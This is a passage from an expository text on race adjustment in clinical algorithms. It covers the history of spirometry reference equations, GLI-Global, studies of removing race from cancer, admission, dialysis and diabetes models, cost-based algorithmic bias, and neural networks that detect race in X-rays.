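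Lung function scores depend on who counts as healthy. Researchers build reference equations from people who don't smoke and report no symptoms, but some of those people may have grown up in polluted air or worked in dusty jobs. If such exposures are more common in one group, that group's "healthy" average reflects some lung damage.

### The job applicant and the patient

Racial comparisons of lung volume began as a defence of slavery. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, reported a 20% "deficiency" in the lungs of Black people. After the Civil War, Benjamin Gould measured Union soldiers and reported average volumes 4 to 12% lower for Black soldiers. The correction factors of the 1970s also assumed a racial difference, but they lowered the standard for Black people.

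In 1974 Rossiter and Weill studied Black and White asbestos workers and proposed a correction factor of 1.132. Dividing the White reference values by this factor lowers them to 88% for Black workers, as intended. Adibi and Sadatsafavi write that the values are multiplied by the factor, but that would raise the standard for Black workers. Rossiter and Weill attributed the difference to body build, so their correction treated lower volumes in Black workers as harmless.

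In the cotton industry, the choice of reference values could affect who was hired. Cotton dust can cause a lung disease called byssinosis, so mills had reason to test people before hiring them. In *Differences in Pulmonary Function Tests Among Whites, Blacks, and American Indians*, Lanese, Keller and colleagues (1978) examined results from 4,209 job applicants at a textile company and noted that occupational health workers had no standards for non-White workers. A healthy Black applicant could therefore look impaired when compared with White norms. RT Magazine reports that using White norms led to people being denied jobs and insurance.

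When the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed rules on cotton dust in the Federal Register (1976), it asked whether lung tests should "be applied differently to different ethnic groups". Its 1978 standard required testers to multiply the predicted lung function values for Black workers by 0.85. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, this adjustment was meant to prevent discrimination against Black applicants.

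The same factor also reduced medical attention. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Cotton dust* (2014), required a test every year or two for exposed workers, but every six months for anyone with an FEV1 below 80% of the predicted value. Anyone below 60% also needed a detailed examination by a physician. If the predicted value for a White worker was 4.0 litres, the six-month rule applied below 3.2 litres, but for a Black worker of the same age, sex and height it applied only below 2.72 litres. A Black applicant who blew 3.0 litres would look fit to an employer, but once hired he would wait a year or two for his next test instead of six months, unless his breathing worsened measurably during a shift. If dust at an earlier job had caused his low volume, the longer wait could harm him.

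OSHA (2019) replaced the 0.85 factor with race-specific values from a national health survey and added a factor of 0.88 for Asian Americans. It also changed the trigger for six-monthly tests from 80% of the predicted value to the lower limit of normal. Workers of mixed race have to choose the category that describes them best.

Race adjustment was less common in clinics. In a survey of 181 American and Canadian laboratories around 1990, 53% applied no ethnic correction. The American Thoracic Society (ATS) and the European Respiratory Society began to recommend race-specific equations only in 2005.

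The man in group B who blows 2.9 litres has a normal race-specific score of −1.0, which helps him get a job but may delay his diagnosis if he is ill. Leigh describes research suggesting that race-based equations can classify severe lung disease in Black patients as moderate, in *Race-Based Equations May Lead to Under-Treatment of Lung Disease in Black Patients*. *Race-specific spirometry equations may overestimate asthma control in Black children and adolescents* raises a similar concern about asthma.

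Whether the lower volumes are harmless depends partly on anatomy. Hankinson, Kinsley and Wagner (1996), in *Comparison of Spirometric Reference Values for Caucasian and African American Blue-Collar Workers*, thought the racial difference most likely came from the use of standing height, since people of the same height can have trunks of different lengths. But the paper on asthma cites several later studies in which body proportions did not explain the difference.

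### From GLI-2012 to GLI-Global

The Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research collaboration, published race-specific equations for predicting lung function in 2012. They were based on data from 74,187 people in 33 countries who reported no tobacco use or respiratory symptoms. The GLI-2012 equations give different predictions for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people, and an average of the four for everyone else.

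In 2022 the GLI produced a single equation, GLI-Global. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* explains that the researchers used the same people and statistical methods but left out race. They gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups, so that each of the four groups contributed equally. The ATS recommended the new equation for all patients in *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023), but cautioned about "the uncertain effects and potential harms of this change".

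Many people call GLI-Global "race-neutral". *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out that the term refers to how doctors select the equation, since they use the same one for every patient. The equation is still a composite of the race-specific ones, and its predictions depend on which groups went into it and in what proportions.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that any such average implies an assumption about why the groups differ. They divide a person's lung function into an ideal value and a deficit due to harmful exposures:

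measured function = ideal function − deficit

The gap between White people and another group may come from different ideals, different deficits or both. Let φ be the part of the gap that comes from deficits:

φ = (group's average deficit − White average deficit) / (White average function − group's average function)

If φ is 0, exposures explain none of the gap, and the group's own average is the right standard of health. If φ is 1, exposures explain all of it, and the White average is the right standard (at least for judging what the group would achieve with White people's exposures). An averaged equation lies somewhere between these, and its position gives the value of φ for which it would be correct:

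implied φ = (GLI-Global prediction − group's GLI-2012 prediction) / (White GLI-2012 prediction − group's GLI-2012 prediction)

In the constructed example, the pooled reference of 3.7 litres is halfway between 3.4 and 4.0, so the implied φ is 50%.

To estimate the real figure, Adibi and Sadatsafavi used lung tests from 9,878 adults in NHANES, a national health survey, from 2007 to 2012. They moved each group's GLI-2012 predictions towards the White ones in steps, recalculated the z-scores at each step, and found the step whose z-scores best matched those from GLI-Global. The best match was 62% for Black adults and 39% for Asian adults. Using percentages of predicted volume instead of z-scores gave 63% and 40%. They also report 13% for people of other or mixed race, but the four groups they list, including Hispanic adults, already account for all 9,878 people, so it is unclear whom that figure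 describes.

Using GLI-Global is therefore equivalent to assuming that exposures caused 62% of the gap in FEV1 between Black and White adults. The 62% isn't evidence that they did, because it comes from averaging four particular groups equally, which the GLI chose to do for equal representation. With only two groups, the implied φ would be the weight given to White people, so it would be 50% with equal weights and 90% if White people made up nine tenths of the total.

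Adibi and Sadatsafavi compare the figure with earlier estimates from the same survey. The team that made those estimates, which included both of them, attributed 26.3% of the Black–White gap and 6.6% of the Asian–White gap to social conditions. If those estimates are right, GLI-Global corrects too much. But a survey can't record everything that harms lungs over a lifetime, and poorly measured exposures would make the estimates too low.

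Race-specific equations also assume a value for φ, namely 0. If the true value is 26.3%, 0 is closer to it than 62% is, but the two errors have different consequences. In the constructed example, the right reference for group B would then be about 3.56 litres. Using the group's own average of 3.4 litres would hide some disease, while using 3.77 litres, the reference implied by 62%, would make some healthy people look ill.

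### Which scores predict death equally well

A reference equation predicts how well patients' lungs would work if they were healthy, so researchers can't check it directly on patients. Instead, they have asked which scores are associated with the same outcomes in every group. Adibi and Sadatsafavi interpret this as a test of sufficiency.

Suppose that, among men of the same age and height, the risk of death depends only on how many litres of air they can blow out. With each group's own reference, a z-score of −1.0 means 3.5 litres in group A and 2.9 litres in group B. The men in group B have a higher risk at the same score, so sufficiency fails. With the pooled reference, the same score means the same number of litres in both groups, so sufficiency holds. Parity and sufficiency conflict here, as they generally do when groups differ in how common an outcome is.

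Race helps to predict how much air a healthy person will blow out, given age, sex and height, but it seems to add little to a prediction of death once the amount of air is also known. Burney and Hooper found in 2012 that Black and White Americans with the same FVC had the same risk of death. Adam Gaffney and colleagues found that Black participants in an older round of NHANES had a higher death rate, but that the difference disappeared after adjustment for FVC in litres or as a percentage of the White prediction.

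Adibi and Sadatsafavi credit these physicians with discovering sufficiency before computer scientists formalised it. Cleary's 1966 rule for educational tests had already required something very similar.

Equal death rates at the same FVC don't prove that a lower FVC is harmful. Suppose smaller lungs did no harm to Black people, but poverty and worse medical care raised their death rate by as much as damaged lungs would have. Black and White people with the same FVC would then die at the same rate by coincidence.

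Outcomes more directly related to the lungs are less open to this objection. Elmaleh-Sachs and colleagues found race-specific scores no more accurate than averaged ones at predicting hospitalisation and death from lower respiratory disease. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* reports no advantage for race-specific equations in predicting breathlessness or chest scan findings in two groups of smokers. Equations that were not race-specific placed up to 19% of the Black participants in a more severe disease class. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites a similar lack of benefit in predicting complications after surgery.

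These later studies mostly compare predictive accuracy, though, which is not the same as sufficiency. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show how misleading accuracy can be here. They took NHANES participants who had smoked or had respiratory symptoms or disease, and scored them in three ways. One was a deliberately absurd equation that predicted the same FEV1 for everybody. These are the AUCs for some of the outcomes:

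| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The absurd equation predicts death best because it doesn't remove the effect of age. FEV1 falls as people get older, so a low score is partly a sign of old age, which makes death more likely. The equation's accuracy doesn't mean doctors should hold an 80-year-old to the standard of a 20-year-old. Similarly, a race-averaged score could predict death well partly because it carries information about race, which is associated with other causes of death. The matched comparisons by Burney and Hooper and by Gaffney and colleagues are therefore better evidence for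 GLI-Global than its accuracy in predicting death.

### Who is reclassified

James Diao and colleagues estimated in 2024 what a complete switch from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global would do in the United States. The switch would change whether 12.5 million people have a finding of impaired breathing. These are the net changes for Black and White people:

| Classification | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
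| Low volume without obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe impairment under medical rating guides | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Annual disability pay for veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

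Under GLI-Global, the number of Black people with low volume and no obstruction would rise by 141%, and the number of White people would fall by 69%. But the scores predicted symptoms, disease and death about as accurately as before. Diao and colleagues explain that GLI-Global flags more Black people and fewer White people, both among those who go on to have an outcome and among those who don't. These opposite changes don't show up when accuracy is averaged over all patients and thresholds.

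Some of the estimates exaggerate the practical effect. The firefighting figures cover working-age adults exposed to dust or fumes, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs questioned the estimates. Most diagnoses also depend on more than spirometry.

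### One score for several decisions

Supporters of GLI-Global argue that race is a poor measure of ancestry, and that race-specific equations can make the effects of pollution and poverty look natural. Gaffney, Woolhandler and Himmelstein made the medical case for dropping race adjustment, but they acknowledged a "hitch": more Black people would be diagnosed. A diagnosis helps patients who need treatment, but it can hurt people who have to prove they are well, and sometimes patients too. Bonner and colleagues found in 2023 that surgeons were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients when the test results came from a race-neutral equation. Surgery might have cured some of these patients, though others might have been too ill to have it safely.

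Critics of GLI-Global can also argue that it is wrong for every group by design. In the constructed example, the pooled limit of 2.74 litres is too high for healthy men in group B and too low for men in group A. A man in group A who blows 4.0 litres when healthy could lose 30% of his lung function and still test as normal. Supporters can reply that a race-specific limit is right only if the healthy volunteers really had undamaged lungs. They can also point out that a doctor who knows a patient's earlier results can notice a decline without a reference population.

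The data behind both sets of equations also have weaknesses. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that some study sites assigned one race to all their participants, and that the data on Black people came only from the United States. GLI-Global uses these same race labels to calculate its weights, so the equation still depends on them even though doctors no longer enter a patient's race. The GLI's researchers maintain that the weights make little difference.

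Doctors and the public seem to disagree about the change. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) surveyed American lung specialists in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*. Of the 66 who replied, 64% preferred race-averaged equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. The response rate was only 29%, and nearly all respondents worked at academic centres. In an international survey of 994 adults by Adibi, Sadatsafavi and others, 40% preferred GLI-2012 and 28% preferred GLI-Global. Many respondents to that survey also didn't see themselves in the racial categories that existing medical algorithms offer.

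In *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*, Hughes (2024) recalls his earlier proposal to note a patient's ethnic origin in the report without correcting the lung volumes. Doctors could then take ethnicity into account, but they might do so in different ways. An employer with a fixed cutoff would see only the uncorrected number.

Another possibility is to use GLI-Global in clinics and race-specific equations in hiring. Adibi and Sadatsafavi consider sufficiency appropriate for clinical care but point out that employers and insurers use the same scores. With different equations, each use could have the fairness criterion that suits it. But the same person could then be classed as ill at the clinic and healthy at work, and medical and other uses are not always easy to separate. A veteran who claims disability pay benefits from a lower score, while an applicant to the fire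 service benefits from a higher one. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung Function Assessments* reports that the medical rating guides used for compensation have already moved away from race, and that the researchers behind that change warn against relying too heavily on cutoffs. Sanja Stanojevic, who co-chairs the GLI, told Harvard Public Health that removing race was right but that "we can't just change the equation without changing those downstream effects".

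For jobs, it may be better to change the test. A percentage of a predicted value shows how someone compares with people of the same age, sex and height, whereas a firefighter needs enough air to do the work. A short man of 60 can pass with a volume at which a tall man of 25 would fail. A 1974 study of 244 asbestos workers found no racial difference in the breathing capacity needed for a given level of exercise. That suggests setting a single requirement in litres or, better still, testing people on the work directly. A requirement in litres would still exclude more people from groups with smaller lungs, including women, so an employer would have to show that the job needs that much air.

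## Three studies of deleting race from a model

The calculators for births, infections, kidneys and lungs are part of a wider change. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Some of the replacements also added new variables, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of removing race. Three studies isolate this effect better by comparing results for the same patients with and without race in the model. They concern the return of colorectal cancer, admission from an emergency department, and deaths at dialysis centres.

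### Cancer recurrence

After surgery for colorectal cancer, patients have regular tests for recurrence, and a risk score can help doctors decide which patients to monitor most closely. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, studied 4,230 patients who had surgery between 2008 and 2013 in the Kaiser Permanente Southern California health system. The cancer returned within three years in 9.5% of White, 12.5% of Asian and Pacific Islander, 13.0% of Hispanic and 13.8% of Black patients.

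Khor and colleagues built four models from the same clinical variables, such as the stage of the cancer and the number of affected lymph nodes:

- The race-neutral model omits race and ethnicity.
- The race-sensitive model includes them and lets their effect vary with the stage of the cancer.
- The interaction model lets race and ethnicity change the effect of every variable.
- The race-stratified model is a separate model for each group.

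They tested each model on patients whose data they had not used to fit it. A predicted risk of 5% or more counted as high. They chose a low cutoff because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. These are the results for the two simplest models:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrences missed, race omitted | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
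| Recurrences missed, race included | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, race omitted | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, race included | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

The model without race missed more recurrences in all three minority groups and fewer in White patients. The overall share missed was almost the same, at 7.2% without race and 7.3% with it. The recurrence rates imply that the race-neutral model missed recurrences in about 7 White patients and 27 others, while the race-sensitive model missed them in about 17 White patients and 18 others. The large improvement for Asian patients from including race is about five people.

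The race-neutral model was well calibrated for all patients together but not for Black patients, for whom the calibration slope was 1.51. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together, and here the model overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. The race-sensitive model had a slope of 1.09 for Black patients. A race term alone would mainly have moved all Black patients' scores in the same direction, so most of this improvement probably came from letting the effect of race vary with stage.

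The two more elaborate models, the interaction model and the race-stratified model, did worse, probably because the groups were too small. Only about 60 of the 490 Asian patients had a recurrence, and the interaction model's calibration slope for them was 0.58, so its predictions were too extreme. The race-stratified model missed nearly equal shares of recurrences in every group (8.3 to 9.5%), but its AUC was lower than the race-neutral model's in all four groups.

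Khor and colleagues concluded that including race made the predictions fairer on several measures. They measured unfairness as the gap between the best and worst groups, and this gap can shrink because the best group does worse. Including race narrowed the gap in AUC from 0.073 to 0.047, mainly because the AUC for Black patients, which had been the highest, fell from 0.79 to 0.76. It also widened the gap in false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points.

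They also calculated each model's net benefit, which counts every recurrence caught and subtracts a nineteenth as much for every false alarm, the weight implied by the 5% cutoff. A perfect model would score 100%. Including race raised the score from 65.7% to 67.5% for Asian patients and from 65.2% to 66.2% for Hispanic patients, but lowered it from 62.7% to 60.4% for White patients and from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients. For Hispanic patients, watching everyone closely would have scored 67.5%, better than any of the models. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that better calibration improved decisions for Black patients at this cutoff.

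### Emergency admissions

In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026), Licoppe, An and colleagues used records of 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2019. They trained two neural networks to predict whether a patient would be admitted. Both used information available on arrival, such as age, vital signs, an urgency rating and the words describing the complaint, and one also used race. Networks with the same inputs can still differ by chance, so the researchers gave both the same starting values and the same training data in the same order, then averaged the results of 50 runs.

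The hospital admitted 43.4% of White patients, 31.1% of Asian patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. Sensitivity in the table below is the share of admitted patients whose admission the model predicted, and specificity is the share of the others whom it predicted would go home:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in predicted chance when race is added | +1.9 points | −3.1 points | −5.0 points | −1.2 points |
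| Sensitivity without race | 0.647 | 0.535 | 0.489 | 0.580 |
| Sensitivity with race | 0.654 | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.545 |
| Specificity without race | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity with race | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Adding race barely changed the overall AUC, from 0.8381 to 0.8388. But the model with race predicted far fewer of the admissions among Black and Hispanic patients. Licoppe and colleagues warn that such a model may underestimate these patients' need for admission, and they recommend against including race in clinical models without first checking its effect.

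Although sensitivity fell, the model became slightly better at predicting what the hospital would do for Black and Hispanic patients. Among the Black patients used for testing, adding race lost about 735 correct predictions of admission but removed about 774 false ones, so accuracy rose from 78.6% to 78.8%. For Hispanic patients, it rose from 79.6% to 80.4%. About half of the Black patients whose predictions changed went home, as one would expect if their chance of admission was close to 50%.

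Licoppe and colleagues call the changes in predicted chances large, with effect sizes of 1.00 standard deviation for White patients, −1.23 for Black patients and −1.35 for Hispanic patients. These figures imply a standard deviation of only 2 to 4 percentage points, but the chance of admission varies far more than that between patients. The effect sizes therefore don't show that the changes were large in practice.

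The researchers also repeated the comparison after duplicating records from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size. The average change from adding race grew to +3.2 points for White patients and shrank to −1.5 points for Black patients. The abstract reports these percentages alongside effect sizes from the original data. The result is unsurprising because White patients went from 59% of the data to 20%, so the average estimated by a model without race moved away from their rate and towards those of the other groups.

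### Why the two results point in opposite directions

In both studies, adding race moved each group's scores towards the rate recorded for similar patients in that group. Among patients with similar clinical records, the minority groups had more cancer recurrences but fewer admissions than White patients, so adding race raised their recurrence scores and lowered their admission scores. With a fixed cutoff, higher scores lead to fewer missed cases and more false alarms, and lower scores have the opposite effect.

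If we count only missed cases, whether deleting race seems to help or harm a group depends mainly on the sign of that group's coefficient. This is also why removing race from UTICalc reduced missed infections among Black children.

The studies also differ in what the recorded outcome measures. Cancer recurrence is a medical event, whereas hospital admission depends on decisions by staff and patients. Staff may take some patients' complaints less seriously, and patients without good insurance may refuse to stay. If so, a model that includes race would learn to repeat this undertreatment. But White patients may also be sicker in ways the arrival data don't capture, or other patients may more often come to the emergency department with problems a family doctor could treat. In that case, the model without race overestimates how many Black and Hispanic patients need a bed.

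Admission records can't distinguish these explanations. Following the patients who went home would help, since those who should have stayed would be more likely to return seriously ill or to die.

The cancer study also has this problem to some extent. Khor and colleagues inferred recurrences from diagnosis codes and patterns of treatment, so they might have missed recurrences in patients who received less care. If that happened more often in minority groups, their true risk was even higher than the race-sensitive model estimated.

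### Ratings of dialysis centres

Medicare, the American public health insurer, publishes mortality ratings for dialysis centres. They are based on a standardised mortality ratio:

ratio = deaths at the centre / deaths expected among patients like the centre's own

A ratio above 1 means more deaths than expected. The expected number comes from a model that is fitted to dialysis patients nationwide and has included race and ethnicity. But in July 2025, Medicare stopped collecting that information on the form completed when patients begin treatment. It hasn't yet said how it will calculate future ratings.

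Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation that Kalli Koukounas Green, Amal Trivedi and others published in November 2026. They used data from 2017 to 2020 to rate 6,895 dialysis centres with and without race and ethnicity in the mortality model. When race and ethnicity were left out, 27% of the centres serving the highest proportions of Black patients moved to a better category, as did nearly 22% of those serving the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of the centres serving fewer disadvantaged patients moved to a worse one. The gap in ratings between centres with more and fewer disadvantaged patients nearly disappeared, although patients' care had not changed.

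The cancer and admission models predict what will happen to a patient, and a doctor could use the prediction to decide the patient's care. The dialysis model instead sets a standard for judging dialysis centres. If it predicts fewer deaths among Black patients, a centre with many Black patients looks worse for the same number of deaths, though the prediction doesn't directly deny those patients anything.

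A model that includes race predicts fewer deaths among Black dialysis patients in the United States because they tend to survive longer than others. In *Risk Adjustment and the Assessment of Disparities in Dialysis Mortality Outcomes*, Kalbfleisch, Wolfe and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including better nutrition and better health at the start of dialysis. They studied the tenth of centres with the highest proportion of Black patients in 2010. These centres had 7% fewer deaths than expected when the model left out race, but 6% more when it included race.

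An example shows how this can happen. Suppose that Black patients are a third less likely to die than other patients at the same centre, and that centre 2 provides worse care, which raises everyone's risk of death by a fifth:

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among Black patients | 20 of 200 (10%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |
| Deaths among other patients | 120 of 800 (15%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
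| All deaths | 140 of 1,000 | 132 of 1,000 |
| Ratio without race | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Ratio with race, all patients pooled | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Ratio with race, compared within centres | 0.92 | 1.10 |

When the model leaves out race, centre 2 looks better than centre 1 because most of centre 2's patients belong to the group that survives longer. Including race corrects the order, but the size of the correction depends on how one estimates the race coefficient. Pooling the patients from both centres would attribute some of centre 2's poor care to Black patients, since that centre treats most of them. Medicare's model avoids this by comparing patients within the same centre, which recovers the true difference of 20% in the example.

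Including race in this way assumes that any difference between Black and other patients at the same centre comes from the patients and not from their care. If every centre treated its Black patients worse than its other patients, the model would add the resulting deaths to the expected number, and no centre would look bad because of them. Healthcare Economist, a health policy website, summarises an article with a similar objection to including race in formulas that reward providers, where it is likely to stand in for differences in the effort they make for each group. Medicare has mostly left race out of such formulas.

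Kalbfleisch and colleagues reply that adjusting for race reveals a disparity here instead of hiding one. The National Quality Forum, which reviews such measures, is generally wary of adjustments that can obscure disparities, but it approved this one in 2011. Leaving race out of the rating also means assuming that Black and other patients are equally likely to survive with the same care, which is doubtful when Black patients survive longer at the same centres.

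A ratio above 1 still doesn't prove that a centre provides poor care. Kalbfleisch and colleagues found that mortality relative to expectation generally rose with a centre's share of Black patients, and that the rise was steeper among its other patients. The centres with the most Black patients drew them from areas where household incomes averaged $39,000, compared with $50,000 elsewhere. Adjusting for the economic conditions of patients' zip codes hardly changed the results, but zip codes are a crude measure of how individual patients live.

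### How often race changes a decision

One way to decide whether a model should include race is to ask how much including it benefits patients. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, argues that leaving race out lowers patients' well-being whenever it changes the best decision, whether or not race has a causal link to the illness. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, estimated the size of this loss.

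The data came from a survey of about 18,000 American adults. A model that predicted diabetes from age and body mass index was badly calibrated within racial groups. Among Asian adults with an estimated risk of 1%, about 2% had diabetes. Among White adults with an estimated risk of 2%, just under 1.5% did. Adding family history, waist size, income, insurance and other variables did not fix the problem.

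Coots and colleagues assumed that detecting a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a test. For a person with a risk of p, the expected gain from testing, measured in units of that cost, is then:

gain = 70 × p − 1

Testing is worthwhile if the risk is above 1/70, or about 1.4%. Suppose a test costs $100, including the patient's time. An Asian adult with an estimated risk of 1% and a true risk of 2% would miss a test with a net benefit of (70 × 2% − 1) × $100 = $40. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a White patient with an estimated risk of 1.9% and a true risk of 1.3%, who would get an unnecessary test at a net loss of $9 by the same formula.

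Most people would get the same advice with or without race in the model: 84% of Asian adults, 93% of White adults, 96% of Hispanic adults and 97% of Black adults. The average gain from including race was therefore only about $1.50 per person. It was nearly $8 for Asian adults, $1.60 for White adults and a few cents for Black and Hispanic adults.

The same researchers found a similar pattern for three other decisions in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*. They measured gains in units equal to the benefit of treating or screening one person who really needs it:

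| Decision | Same advice with and without race | Gain from the model without race, per 10,000 people | Further gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

As with UTICalc, these gains are small because adding race mostly changes the advice for people near the cutoff, where the benefits of acting roughly equal the drawbacks. Coots and colleagues argue that if the gains are this small, other concerns, such as a loss of trust in medicine, may be enough to justify leaving race out.

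The argument is weaker when treatment is scarce. If there were only enough diabetes tests for the riskiest half of Americans, the cutoff would be about 6%. Someone at that cutoff who missed a test would lose 70 × 6% − 1 = 3.2 units, or $320. If statins were limited to the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease, adding race to the model would gain Black patients about 80 per 10,000, compared with 533 from the model without race. Other patients' losses would offset part of this gain, because those who lost their place would also have benefited from statins.

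All these estimates assume that the predictions that use race are correct. More information can't make the best possible decision worse, but a model has to estimate the effect of race from limited data and may get it wrong. In the cancer study, including race lowered the overall net benefit from 65.4% to 64.6%.

### Race and the quality of the data

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) give another reason to include race: medical records may be less reliable for some groups. They predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black and the rest White.

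A family history of the disease is a standard predictor. Black participants were slightly more likely than White participants to have cancer (1.5% versus 1.3%), but less likely to report an affected relative (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2% versus 4.4%). If doctors ask Black patients about their families less often, or if Black patients have less information about their relatives, then the lack of a recorded family history is weaker evidence that a Black patient's risk is low.

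In a model without race, a reported family history multiplied everyone's odds of cancer by 1.26. When Zink and colleagues added race and let it change the effect of family history, the odds ratio was 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of White participants. The model without race therefore underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race raised their share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening. The overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613.

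Underreporting alone probably can't explain such a large difference in the effect of family history. Suppose that only half of the Black participants with an affected relative reported it. Of every 1,000 Black participants, 59 would report an affected relative and another 59 would have one but not report it. The 59 who didn't report one would make up only 6% of the people with no reported history and would raise that group's average risk by about 5%. This would lower an odds ratio of 1.80 to about 1.7, but the actual figure was 1.02 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.34). Mistaken reports, chance or other differences between the groups must account for much of the gap. By the same reasoning, hidden family histories would explain only a small part of the 1.38. Zink and colleagues mention differences in screening, access to care and environment as likely causes.

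Including race can still improve the predictions, because a model should give family history less weight in a group where it predicts less, whatever the reason. But estimating separate effects for each group takes a lot of data. Zink and colleagues had almost 54,000 Black participants and let race change the effect of one variable. Khor and colleagues had 554 Black patients, and the predictions got worse when they let race change the effect of every variable.

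### Accurate predictions of a biased outcome

Both frameworks assume that the recorded outcome is the right thing to predict. If the record is biased, a model that predicts it accurately will repeat the bias. Coots et al. and Zink et al. both acknowledge that including race may not help in such cases and could make matters worse.

The best-known example is a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The score predicted health care costs rather than illness, and the health system spent less on Black patients because they had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

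Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year in group A but $1,600 in group B, and patients with predicted costs of $8,000 or more get extra help. If a model predicts costs perfectly, people in group A will qualify for help with four conditions, but people in group B will need five.

Whether this score is fair depends on the outcome used to check it. If the outcome is cost, the score satisfies sufficiency, because people with the same score have the same costs in both groups. If the outcome is the number of conditions, sufficiency fails, because at a score of $8,000 people in group B have one more condition. Whether separation holds and whether group adds information also depend on the outcome. The definitions of unconditional and conditional parity don't include the outcome, but the score they apply to is still fitted to one. A programme could help equal shares of both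 groups and still choose the most expensive patients in each instead of the sickest.

Deleting the group variable can reduce this kind of bias. If the groups were the same size at every number of conditions, a model without group would predict $1,800 per condition, and everyone would need five conditions to get help. If the hospital did admit too few Black and Hispanic patients, this is the strongest argument for leaving race out of the admission model. But deletion doesn't help much if the other predictors contain the same bias. A model that used last year's spending to predict this year's would still give lower scores to group B, because less was spent on those patients last year too.

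A better remedy is to change what the model predicts. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the score's manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of costs and active chronic conditions. This version reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. An emergency department could likewise try to predict which patients turn out to need hospital treatment instead of which ones the staff admit. That would be harder because the hospital often doesn't learn what happened to the patients it sent home.

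## Neural networks that infer group membership from other inputs

Each model in the previous section had a list of named inputs, so deleting race meant deleting one of them. A neural network that analyses X-rays instead takes in the brightness values of thousands of pixels, which together can reveal a patient's race even though no single pixel does. A doctor's notes can also reveal race, through a name, a first language or a neighbourhood. Leaving group membership out of a network's inputs may therefore change its predictions very little.

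### Race in X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The networks also worked on images from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data. Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from such images.

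The researchers tried to find the source of the signal but could not. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and diagnoses alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Removing bone density information from the images made little difference, and a ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. Even images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels predicted race better than chance.

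Gichoya and colleagues concluded that the networks were not relying on proxies such as body build or disease, but their tests show only that the recorded measurements don't explain the result. An X-ray shows the shape of a body in far more detail than body mass index does, and the researchers accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

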